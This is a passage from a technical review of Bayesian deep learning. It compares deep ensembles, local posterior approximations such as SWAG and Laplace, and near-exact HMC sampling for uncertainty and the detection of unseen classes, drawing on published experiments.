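For the two networks with 7,452 weights, using several starting points helped more than sampling around one solution. In the last two rows, a single chain did at least as well as the separately trained networks, and more chains added little. The same was true of the two smallest networks, with 850 and 2,386 weights. These results are for familiar data, where modes are likely to disagree less than on letters.

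The 2025 method computes gradients on the full training set, which is too slow for large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapt it to small batches and use the noise in the batch gradients as the only source of randomness. This noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the sampled distribution, so they even it out by rescaling the gradient for each weight. With a fixed step size, the sampler still diverged on a small ResNet with 428,000 weights, so they rejected steps with unusually large numerical errors and adjusted the step size automatically, which fixed the problem.

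The resulting sampler, pSMILE, works on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a vision transformer with 22 million and a small language model with 10.8 million. On the language model, it improved on the trained starting point at every initial step size tested, across four orders of magnitude, while SGHMC failed badly when the step size was poorly chosen.

The cyclical sampler of Zhang and colleagues, cSGLD, was still competitive in these tests. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 91.40% and an average log probability of −0.258, compared with 91.35% and −0.260 for pSMILE. pSMILE did better with the vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an accuracy of 77.3% against 76.4% and an average log probability of −0.771 against −0.782.

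## Do different modes give different predictions, and how many are needed?

Separately trained networks differ more in their predictions than weight settings sampled around any one of them do. Fort and colleagues measured this in 2019 by comparing the networks' predicted classes as well as their weights. Comparing predictions can reveal relabelled copies of one network, which the checks on cyclical sampling could not do.

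### Comparing weights and comparing predictions

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The small one reached 64% test accuracy, the medium one 71%, and a ResNet-20 90%. They repeated parts of the work with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

To compare weights, they used the cosine similarity:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀθ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two networks' weight vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Predictions were compared by measuring the share of test images to which two networks assign different classes.

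Weights saved at different times in one training run were similar in both direction and predictions. Weights from separate runs were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the runs learned different functions, because copies of one network with the hidden units reordered would also have weights pointing in very different directions. The predictions are better evidence. Any two runs differed in their predictions about as much as any other two, so no two seem to have ended at the same function.

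A random seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately. Both made the predictions differ, and the initial weights had the larger effect.

They then sampled around each solution in four ways that imitate single-mode approximations:

- Random directions: step away from the trained weights in a random direction, by varying distances.
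- Dropout: switch off units at varying rates.
- Diagonal Gaussian: take the mean and variance of each weight over the last stretch of training, and draw every weight independently.
- Low-rank Gaussian: keep only the main directions in which the weights moved during that stretch.

On a two-dimensional map of the predictions, samples from all four methods stayed close to the run they came from. None overlapped with another run, although some had moved a long way in weight space.

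### The diversity–accuracy plot

A poor network disagrees with a good one simply by making mistakes, so raw disagreement tends to be higher for bad samples. Fort and colleagues therefore divided d, the share of predictions that differ, by the sampled network's error rate, 1 − a, and plotted the result against its accuracy, a. They also derived two idealised limits for d, where a* is the accuracy of the reference network and C is the number of classes.

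The upper limit assumes that the two networks' errors are unrelated:

d = (1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right. The third covers images that both get wrong in different ways.

The lower limit assumes that the second network is only a damaged copy of the first, with some of its answers switched at random:

d = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1)

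Suppose the reference network is 90% accurate on ten classes. A sample that is 85% accurate would disagree with it on 5.6% of images at the lower limit and 23.3% at the upper limit. If the sample is also 90% accurate, the limits are 0% and 18.9%. A separately trained network can therefore disagree with the reference and still match its accuracy, which a damaged copy of the reference cannot do.

Samples around one solution lost accuracy as they became more diverse. Separately trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than all four sampling methods, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks. They still fell short of the upper limit, so they shared some errors.

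Sampling around one solution mostly leaves correct answers alone and changes answers on images that the network had already misclassified, so the local samples were not just randomly damaged copies. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, their changes fitted a curve in which a correct answer changes with probability p and a wrong answer with probability p^0.22. If 5% of the correct answers change, so do about 52% of the wrong ones.

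### Disagreement on house numbers

The test closest to the notMNIST experiment used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as unseen classes. Fort and colleagues drew five weight settings with each method and measured how much the resulting networks disagreed.

| Source of the five weight settings | Disagreement on SVHN | Share of the value for separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 | 100% |
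| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 | 40% |
| Different times in one training run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

The absolute values are uncertain because the formula printed in the paper sums the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network and the average, whereas disagreement is defined as that sum divided by the number of networks, M. If Fort and colleagues computed the sum as printed, every value is five times too large, and the correct disagreement between separate runs is 0.077 nats. The omission may be a misprint, because they call the quantity Jensen–Shannon divergence, which implies the division. The ratios between methods are the same either way.

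Separate runs disagreed about two and a half times as much as the most varied samples around one solution. Among the local methods, random directions gave more than four times the disagreement of the diagonal Gaussian. Much of the gap between a deep ensemble and a typical single-mode approximation may therefore come from a Gaussian that is too narrow, which fits the earlier evidence about missing variance.

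The comparison favored random directions. Fort and colleagues kept samples along these directions as long as their validation accuracy was at least 65%, so some were several points less accurate than the fully trained network, and part of their disagreement may come from this lower accuracy. On corrupted photographs, networks from separate training runs again disagreed most, and their lead over the local methods grew as the corruption got stronger.

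Even 0.384 is small compared with ln 5, or 1.61, the limit that five networks would reach only if each confidently predicted a different class. Finding out whether this disagreement makes ensembles better requires comparing ensembles with single larger networks.

### Restarts and low-loss paths

Cyclical sampling, which produces its weight settings in a single run, gave less varied functions than separate training. Fort and colleagues ran the published cSG-MCMC code with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three random starting points and three 50-epoch cycles per run. Predictions from different cycles of one run differed less than predictions from independent runs, and the gap was statistically significant on both datasets. They attribute the gap to the cycles' shared starting point. This agrees with the mixture experiment in which many restarts seemed to return to modes the chain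 had already visited. Cyclical sampling still did well in absolute terms.

Networks that give different predictions can be connected by a path of low loss. Fort and colleagues showed this by taking points on the straight line between two solutions, where the loss is high, and lowering the training loss from each point until they had a path of low loss. Accuracy stayed almost constant along this path, but the predictions changed gradually, so networks farther along it agreed less with the starting solution.

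This matters for the conjecture behind Ainsworth and colleagues' unit matching, which is that relabelling units brings independently trained networks into one low-loss basin. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Entezari and colleagues formulated and tested the conjecture. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) adds that the basin should be approximately convex. If the conjecture is true, the modes might seem not to be truly separate, and averaging over them might seem pointless.

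Recent work on very wide networks shows why that doesn't follow. Ryum and Kang build on an explanation by Ito and colleagues, in which the two networks' computations run side by side inside the network halfway between them, hardly interfering. Each layer of the halfway network then outputs a scaled-down sum of what the two original networks output at that layer. For a network with L layers, the final logits are

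a_mid(x) = 2^(−L) (a₁(x) + a₂(x))

Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature undoes the shrinkage. The halfway network has a low loss because it acts as a two-member ensemble, so a straight low-loss path can join two networks that classify the same letter differently.

The same mechanism explains why the model average over a Gaussian fails on such a path while the network at the Gaussian's centre does not. At 16 and 32 times the standard width, the squared output of a typical hidden layer, relative to its input, falls in the middle of the path to about a quarter of its value at the ends. The random noise in the weights stays the same size, so it is four times stronger relative to the signal. Ryum and Kang removed most of the rise in loss by multiplying the standard deviations along the path by 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), where τ is the position on the path. This halves them in the middle. The barrier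 between those two posteriors therefore came mostly from the noise level, and it is weak evidence of how different their predictions were.

Researchers can also remove the relabelling symmetry. Ryum and Kang report that when Rossi and colleagues matched the units of separately fitted Gaussian posteriors, the rise in loss between them almost vanished. Another option is to change the prior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) points out that relabelled copies no longer have the same posterior density if the prior treats some weights differently from others. Removing copies can make Gaussians easier to combine and samplers easier to check, but it doesn't make an average less confident about a letter, since the copies all gave the same prediction.

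### Adding modes or sampling more within each

Every extra mode requires training another network. Sampling around a trained network usually requires little or no extra training, though it can slow predictions. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argue that a model average gains little from a second weight setting that gives a similar function to the first, even if both have high posterior density. They conclude that a sample from a new basin usually improves the estimate more than another sample from a basin already sampled.

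Their regression comparison of ensembles with variational inference supports this. They used predictions from 200 HMC chains as the near-exact answer. The distance between the ensemble's predictions and the HMC predictions shrank quickly as they added networks. For variational inference in one basin, the distance hardly changed as they took more samples, because the method was limited by its approximation.

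Wilson and Izmailov then combined both sources of variety in MultiSWAG. It extends SWAG, the single-mode Gaussian method from *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), by fitting one Gaussian to each of several separate training runs and drawing 20 networks from each Gaussian. On blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, MultiSWAG had a lower negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble when both used only a few training runs. With heavy blur, it was still clearly better even when both used many runs.

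A variant that used only the averaged weights of each run, without sampling, also beat the deep ensemble, so part of MultiSWAG's gain comes from a better centre for each mode rather than from the spread around it. The tests used shifted inputs from known classes, not inputs from unseen classes.

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison for unseen classes in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They put a Gaussian over the last-layer weights of each of five separately trained networks and averaged the five predictions. They tested LeNet on MNIST digits against EMNIST handwritten letters, and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The table gives means over five repetitions.

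| Method | Networks | Confidence on digits | Confidence on letters | AUROC, letters | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 1 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.994 | 0.842 | 0.936 | 0.916 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 0.982 | 0.715 | 0.944 | 0.936 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.992 | 0.758 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| MultiSWAG | 5 | 0.993 | 0.761 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
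| Mixture of Laplace | 5 | 0.983 | 0.674 | 0.957 | 0.962 |

Fitting a Gaussian over the last layer of one network lowered confidence on letters more than adding four networks to form an ensemble did. It also lowered confidence on digits, so the ensemble was still better at distinguishing letters from digits. The single Gaussian gave about half of the ensemble's improvement in AUROC over one network, on both letters and house numbers. Using both methods gave the best AUROC in every comparison, but adding Gaussians to an ensemble helped less than adding networks to a single network.

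SWAG had no effect on the letters with either one network or five. Its samples around a LeNet apparently gave almost the same predictions as the network itself. The value of sampling within a mode therefore depends heavily on the method.

Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the prior in a way that favours unfamiliar inputs. They took the widest Gaussian that kept average confidence on held-out familiar images above 0.98 for MNIST and 0.94 for CIFAR-10. A prior chosen for the best predictions on familiar data could have been narrower.

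Results on shifted inputs were less consistent. On rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the Laplace approximation around one network beat the five-network ensemble, and Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that reaching several modes is not the only reason ensembles do well. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the three-network ensemble had a better log-likelihood than the single Laplace approximation. When the corruption was mild, the ensemble was also better calibrated than the mixture of three Laplace approximations, probably because the mixture's added spread made its predictions underconfident.

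Their calculations also help decide how much weight to give each mode. The Laplace approximation's estimates of the posterior probability near each solution, which account for width as well as height, were almost the same for networks that differed only in their initial weights. Weighting the networks equally therefore seems reasonable.

The mixture needed only slightly more computation than the ensemble. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 3.80 seconds with the five networks, 4.04 seconds with the mixture and 114.48 seconds with MultiSWAG, which runs every sampled network separately. MultiSWAG also needed about 2,200 megabytes of memory, compared with 58 for the mixture.

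Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, found much less benefit from sampling within modes. They trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10, combined between one and 16 networks, and repeated each experiment five times. Adding networks lowered the Brier score for every architecture and method. Sampling the last layer's weights, by variational inference or by MCMC on a small weighted subset of the data, typically changed little.

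They also trained each network for ten more epochs at a small constant step size, saving the weights after each epoch. The extra training helped two of the three architectures, but averaging the predictions of the ten saved settings scored almost the same as using only the last one. Training longer had found a better solution but not a varied set of solutions. Holodnak and Wollaber interpret their results as a failure of these simple methods to find variety within a mode, not as proof that there is none. They tested only on familiar photographs, where little variety is expected.

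### Thirty networks and three local approximations

The studies so far used a few ensemble sizes or a few sampling methods. Jordahn and colleagues varied both on a larger scale, and their results show the size at which an ensemble stops benefiting from local spread. They tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small language model on sentiment in film reviews, and a graph network that predicts the energy of molecules. From 30 trained copies of each model, they drew 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20).

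Each trained network was the starting point for three local approximations: SWAG, the last-layer Laplace approximation, and a more flexible version of the Laplace Gaussian. The third was made with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations fitted to the posterior. The Laplace Gaussian is centred on the trained network and adds only spread. SWAG continues training at a constant step size and centres its Gaussian on the average of the weights it passes through, so it changes both the centre and the spread. SWA uses only the centre of the SWAG Gaussian, which helps to separate the two effects.

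The table ranks the five methods by the log probability they gave to the correct answers on familiar test data, averaged over datasets and repetitions. The best possible rank is 1 and the worst is 5.

| Networks in the ensemble | Plain networks | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
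| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Ensembles of plain networks went from last place to first as they grew. They overtook SWAG ensembles somewhere between five and ten members, and both Laplace versions between two and five. For calibration, they already had the best average rank at five members. Accuracy differed little between methods at any ensemble size, so local spread changed how confident the predictions were more than which answers they gave. Ranks don't show the size of each difference, and on the molecules some ensembles with local spread remained marginally ahead.

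Jordahn and colleagues ruled out poor sampling as the cause. Performance stopped improving at about 200 samples, the number they used. Drawing the same number of samples from every member, instead of picking members at random, improved the results only marginally.

Another possible cause is that a large ensemble already has enough variety, so adding local spread makes it too cautious. Jordahn and colleagues examined this by gradually shrinking the covariance of the local Gaussians. At zero covariance, a Laplace ensemble is the plain ensemble, and a SWAG ensemble is the SWA ensemble. The ranking includes both full and zero covariance. For a single network, SWAG (1.4) ranked far better than SWA (3.5), so the full covariance helped. With 20 networks, SWA (2.6) ranked better than SWAG (3.1), so removing the covariance helped.

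A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose the networks' logits average 3 on a familiar kind of image, which alone would give a confidence of 0.95, but the right confidence is 0.90. By the earlier formula for a Gaussian logit, the predictions then need a logit variance of about 2.2. A single network must get all of this variance from local spread. Suppose separately trained networks also differ with a variance of 2.2. An ensemble of M networks then already has, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/M of the variance it needs, so the local covariance should shrink to 1/M of its original size, or a half for two networks and a twentieth for 20. A large ensemble that keeps the full local covariance has about twice the variance it needs, and its confidence falls to about 0.86.

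The calculation assumes that separate networks differ by exactly the right amount on familiar data, which may not be true. Still, it suggests a remedy: choosing the width of the local Gaussians for the ensemble as a whole, since a width that suits one network is likely to be too large for each member of a large ensemble.

On unfamiliar data, by contrast, ensembles with local spread kept a small lead in AUROC, but often made worse predictions on familiar data. Jordahn and colleagues tested the image networks on house numbers and on the other CIFAR dataset, the language model on sentences from financial news, and the molecule model on a different collection of molecules. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a system that mainly has to flag unfamiliar inputs. Eschenhagen and colleagues reported gains from local spread with five networks, and Jordahn and colleagues see no conflict between the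 two sets of results.

### Five networks, more networks, or networks trained to disagree

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes five networks as the common choice, because returns diminish beyond five while computing time, memory and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks. On SVHN, five separate networks have a disagreement of 0.384 nats. The earlier rule that M networks show a fraction 1 − 1/M of the total then implies about 0.43 nats for ten networks and 0.48 for an unlimited number. Going from five to ten would therefore add about 0.05 nats, compared with a maximum entropy of 2.30. The rule is approximate, and it underestimates the benefit of extra networks if the members are confident and disagree sharply.

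The plain ensembles of Jordahn and colleagues kept improving up to 20 networks, so 10 or 20 can still be worth training where small gains in log probability matter. But more networks don't improve every measure. In some of Holodnak and Wollaber's experiments, calibration error was lowest with about three networks and rose as more were added.

Fort and colleagues also suggested designing the ensemble members to differ more. One such method, anchored ensembling, pulls each network's weights toward its own random draw from the prior during training. The members then keep some of the prior's variety where the data provide no information, and the ensemble approximates samples from the posterior.

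*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses one network with several output layers, called heads, to classify satellite and aerial images. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred during training. The usual loss trains every head to predict the correct class of the clean images, but it does not encourage the heads to differ. A second loss term encourages different predictions on the blurred images, which are used without labels. Because the heads share most of their weights, the method needs far less computation than separate networks.

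Disagreement produced this way depends on the images used to encourage it. Heads that learn to disagree on blurred images might disagree on any picture without sharp edges, yet still agree confidently on a sharp photo of an unseen class. A blurred image also still has a correct class, so a network that has learned to be uncertain about it may lose accuracy on shifted inputs, where an ordinary ensemble usually improves accuracy.

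## What near-exact posterior sampling shows about unseen inputs

Deep ensembles, cyclical samplers and Gaussians around several solutions are rough approximations of the posterior. If covering more of the posterior is what lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, a nearly exact sampler should do better than any of them. HMC comes closest to exact sampling. In a very large 2021 test, it distinguished unseen classes from familiar ones only slightly better than a deep ensemble, and it classified corrupted images worse than much simpler methods.

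### Sixty million epochs of HMC

HMC gives every weight a random momentum from a standard Gaussian, then simulates how the weights would roll over the surface U, the negative log of the posterior. Each small step of the simulation, called a leapfrog step, updates the momentum m and the weights θ in turn:

m ← m − (ε/2) ∇U(θ)

θ ← θ + ε m

m ← m − (ε/2) ∇U(θ)

After many such steps, the end point becomes the candidate for the next sample. Exact simulation would keep the total energy H = U(θ) + ½‖m‖² constant, but steps of finite size ε make it drift. The sampler accepts the candidate with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)) and otherwise keeps the old weights. This test removes the error due to the step size, which SGLD and cSG-MCMC leave in.

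In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with the CIFAR-10 training set. They let the weights roll for a time of πσ/2 per sample, where σ is the standard deviation of the prior. The reason is easiest to see for a weight that the data do not affect. Such a weight swings back and forth as if on a spring, and after time t its value is

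θ(t) = θ₀ cos(t/σ) + σ m sin(t/σ)

At t = πσ/2, the first term is zero and the value is σm, a draw from the prior that doesn't depend on the starting value θ₀.

Each sample from the ResNet-20 posterior took 70,248 leapfrog steps. Each step computes the gradient over the full training set, which takes as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training. Running three chains of 240 samples each, plus the discarded early part of each chain, took over 60 million epochs on 512 TPU chips, enough for 300,000 ordinary training runs of 200 epochs each.

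### R-hat and what one chain covers

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a diagnostic called R-hat to check whether the three chains sampled the same distribution. For any quantity that each sample produces, such as one weight or one predicted probability, R-hat compares two variances:

R̂ = V / W

R-hat is V/W, where W is the average variance within a single chain and V is the variance estimated from all the chains pooled. Some definitions take the square root of this ratio. If the chains all sample the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose two chains give an image a probability of about 0.9 of being a cat, a third gives it about 0.1, and each chain varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. R-hat is then about 86.

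On CIFAR-10 test images, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1. An R-hat of 1.1 means the variance between the chains' averages is a tenth of the variance within a chain. On film reviews, the share was 98%. Most individual weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very high one, so the chains were in different parts of weight space.

The three chains differed in some weights but produced similar ranges of predictions. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues conclude that one long chain can represent the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. A chain can produce varied predictions without jumping between isolated modes, because low-loss paths can connect solutions that make different predictions.

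Deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions about as closely as SGLD did, and more closely than variational inference did. If SGLD stayed near one solution, as it usually does, then reaching several modes brought the ensemble no closer to the posterior than sampling around one mode would have.

However, these R-hat values are for predictions on CIFAR-10 test images. Chains that agree on those images could still disagree on images from unseen classes, where the training data constrain the predictions less.

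### Detecting unseen classes

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested the ResNet-20 on two sets of unseen classes, the photographs of CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. They measured uncertainty by the highest averaged class probability instead of the predictive entropy used on notMNIST. A low maximum indicates an unfamiliar image. The table gives the AUROC.

| Unseen classes | Deep ensemble | HMC |
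|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.853 | 0.881 |

HMC did better on both datasets, as expected if covering the posterior helps, but the gain on CIFAR-100 was tiny. Part of HMC's advantage could come from better classification. It was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and a model that is confident about more of the familiar images separates them more easily from unfamiliar ones.

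The Mahalanobis detector, which was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, did far better than HMC on house numbers. It fits a Gaussian to a network's internal features for each training class, then scores an image by its distance from the nearest class. Its AUROC was 0.991, which means it wrongly ranked about 1% of the pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, compared with about 12% for HMC. Even a very accurate posterior average can miss evidence of unfamiliarity that a simple distance in feature space picks up.

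HMC did worst of the compared methods on shifted inputs, in this case corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, even though several of the others were approximate methods that cover much less of the posterior. On the strongest "pixelate" corruption, HMC's accuracy was 44%, while a single trained network reached 69%.

### Weights that the training data never touch

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a cause in the weights that have no effect on the training images. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight w attached to such a pixel always gets multiplied by zero, so it drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats w as independent of all the other weights W, the posterior splits into two factors:

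p(w, W | D) ∝ p(D | W) p(W) p(w)

The posterior for w is therefore exactly its prior, however many digits the training set contains. Each posterior sample draws w at random from that prior, so when the pixel is nonzero in a test image, each sampled network adds a different random amount to its hidden units.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes w to zero, because the likelihood does not depend on w. The trained network therefore ignores the pixel even when a test image lights it, and so does a deep ensemble of such networks.

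Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the random contributions, because the network is nonlinear. For example, if the rest of the image gives a ReLU unit an input of 0 and the lit pixels add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 0.4s. In a model that is linear in its weights, the noise would average out of the mean prediction.

The result extends from single pixels to any combination of pixels that is constant across the training images. In a convolutional network, whose filters slide over the image, it applies to combinations that are constant across all the small patches a filter sees. Noise tends to break these constant combinations, while shifting, rotating or scaling a digit tends to preserve them. This matches the experiments, in which HMC was most competitive on those geometric changes and weakest on noise, brightness and fog.

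Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions. HMC and a single trained network were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary most, but along the 50 in which they vary least, the single network was very robust and HMC was not. The weights HMC sampled in these low-variance directions had almost exactly the same spread as the prior.

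The EmpCov prior gives first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the training images barely vary. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images, for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The prior helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST, and it did not fix the problem for every type of corruption. Sampling from a narrower version of the posterior, at a temperature of 0.01, helped on some kinds of noise but not on average.

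### What the dark pixels imply for notMNIST

The lemma about untouched weights implies that a near-exact posterior sample would apply random weights to the border pixels that are lit in many notMNIST letters but almost never in MNIST digits. This is an inference, because Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested on house numbers and corrupted digits, not on notMNIST letters.

Each first-layer weight in the fully connected MNIST network had a prior variance of 1/100. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a letter has 50 fully lit pixels that were black in every training digit. Each first-layer unit then receives extra random input with variance 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7. For comparison, 100 fully lit pixels would give a standard deviation of 1 under the same prior. The extra input differs across units and sampled networks, so the networks should disagree more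 about the letter, and the predictive entropy should rise.

Those pixels are dark in images of digits, so entropy on digits would stay low and the AUROC would improve. But the improvement would not depend on several modes or on the shapes of letters. The networks would also become uncertain about a readable digit with a smudge in the corner, the same weakness that lowered HMC's accuracy on corrupted images.

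A deep ensemble trained without a penalty on large weights would get some of the same disagreement from its random starting weights. With the penalty, its networks would respond only to the part of the letter that overlaps with the area where digits appear.

Two experiments could measure how much the border pixels matter. Researchers could black out, in every letter, the pixels that are always black in MNIST and compare the entropy before and after. They could also run HMC with the EmpCov prior, which leaves little randomness in the weights attached to those pixels. If the entropy on letters fell sharply in either case, the border pixels would account for much of the apparent success.

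### Exact inference does not guarantee uncertainty

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue more generally that even perfect posterior sampling need not give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The training data don't directly constrain the predictions there, so they depend on which functions the prior and the network's design make likely.

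The simplest example from Henning and colleagues has only two possible functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g. After enough data, the posterior puts all its probability on g, so posterior samples agree on every input. Even though the inference is correct, disagreement between samples can't reveal which inputs are unfamiliar. A neural network can represent far more than two functions, and Henning and colleagues ask whether this flexibility is enough to guarantee disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

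They look for an answer in infinitely wide networks, where exact inference is possible. If the weights are independent Gaussians whose variance shrinks in proportion to the width, the output is a sum of very many small independent terms. It becomes Gaussian as the width grows, and the network becomes a Gaussian process. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After one training example x₁ with noise variance σ², the remaining variance at an input x is

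Var f(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

The RBF kernel, which is popular outside neural networks, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), where l is a length scale. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere. With σ² = 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the training example and 0.9999 at a distance of 3l. Uncertainty is therefore low near the data and high elsewhere, as detecting unfamiliar inputs requires.

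The kernel of a ReLU network depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The effect is clearest without bias terms, because multiplying the input by a positive number α then multiplies the output by α. Observing the output at x₁ therefore almost fixes the output at every positive multiple of x₁. With k(x₁, x₁) = 1 and the same noise, the posterior variance at αx₁ is about 0.01α². At three times the training input it is 0.09, compared with a prior variance of 9. At half the training input it is 0.0025, lower than the 0.01 at x₁. Bias terms weaken this effect, but the kernel still doesn't measure distance from the data.

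Henning and colleagues compared an RBF kernel with the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network on points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian clusters. Uncertainty followed the clusters closely with the RBF kernel and less closely with the ReLU kernel. HMC on finite ReLU networks gave a pattern similar to the infinite network's already at moderate widths, so the weakness does not come from the infinite limit or from poor approximation.

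A longer follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), trained an infinitely wide ReLU network exactly on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. Its examples show the most uncertain test digit and the least uncertain clothing image, and the digit has much higher uncertainty. This proves that a test digit can get higher uncertainty than an image of clothing, but a comparison of two extremes is weak evidence about the AUROC.

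The weight prior alone can also change uncertainty away from the data. HMC sampling of the same network gave very different uncertainty there when the prior variance shrank with the network's width than when it didn't, although both priors led to a good fit to the data.

Good predictions can conflict with high uncertainty far from the data. In one experiment on data with a repeating pattern, a prior that favours periodic functions gave about half the test error of an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029). It also made the observed data more probable, so Bayesian model comparison would prefer it. But under this prior the pattern continues everywhere, so the predictions are also confident far from the data.

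### Replies to the argument

As a partial remedy, D'Angelo and Henning suggest choosing a network whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel. Networks with cosine activations have such a kernel for most inputs, and they gave low uncertainty near the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere. However, D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between the RBF kernel's uncertainty and the density of the data to deteriorate badly in high dimensions, so this result on two-dimensional data may not carry over to images. Other methods adjust the weight prior to match a desired distribution over functions, but the user has to choose in advance the inputs on which the two should match. Choosing these to cover unknown inputs is close to training on examples of them.

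The experiments on images are less discouraging than the two-dimensional examples. HMC beat deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The exact Gaussian process posterior in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* made less confident predictions than a standard ensemble on the notMNIST letters. Raina and Schmah, who trained on at most 5,000 images, found that their Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks.

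Small training sets do not always favour Bayesian averaging, though. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained on 50 MNIST digits, HMC classified 53.4% of test digits correctly and a single trained network 66.4%. With 100 digits the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were within 0.1 points of each other. Fewer images constrain fewer directions of the weights, so more of the prior's randomness reaches the predictions. Raina and Schmah's averaged network classified better than the ordinary one, which may be because they used variational inference on a different network.

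None of these results contradicts Henning and colleagues, who argue only that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee detection. Their argument means that a good AUROC on one pair of datasets is evidence about the particular prior, network and images tested, and can't be credited to accurate sampling alone.

### Doubts about whether the chains covered the posterior

Another possibility is that the 2021 HMC chains did not sample the posterior accurately. A 2020 statistics blog post, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, had argued that HMC would hardly mix on a model as complicated as a ResNet, meaning that its chains would not move freely through the posterior.

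The threshold for R-hat is disputed. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics software Stan, a participant calls 1.1 loose compared with the recommended 1.01 and says a sizeable fraction of the predictions fail even at 1.1. The participant concedes that with so many quantities and such short chains, a few high values would occur by chance. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives 1.01 as the common threshold and shows that the classical R-hat can miss a failure. In its example, the classical value is 1, but the split version, which treats the halves of each chain as separate chains, is 1.56.

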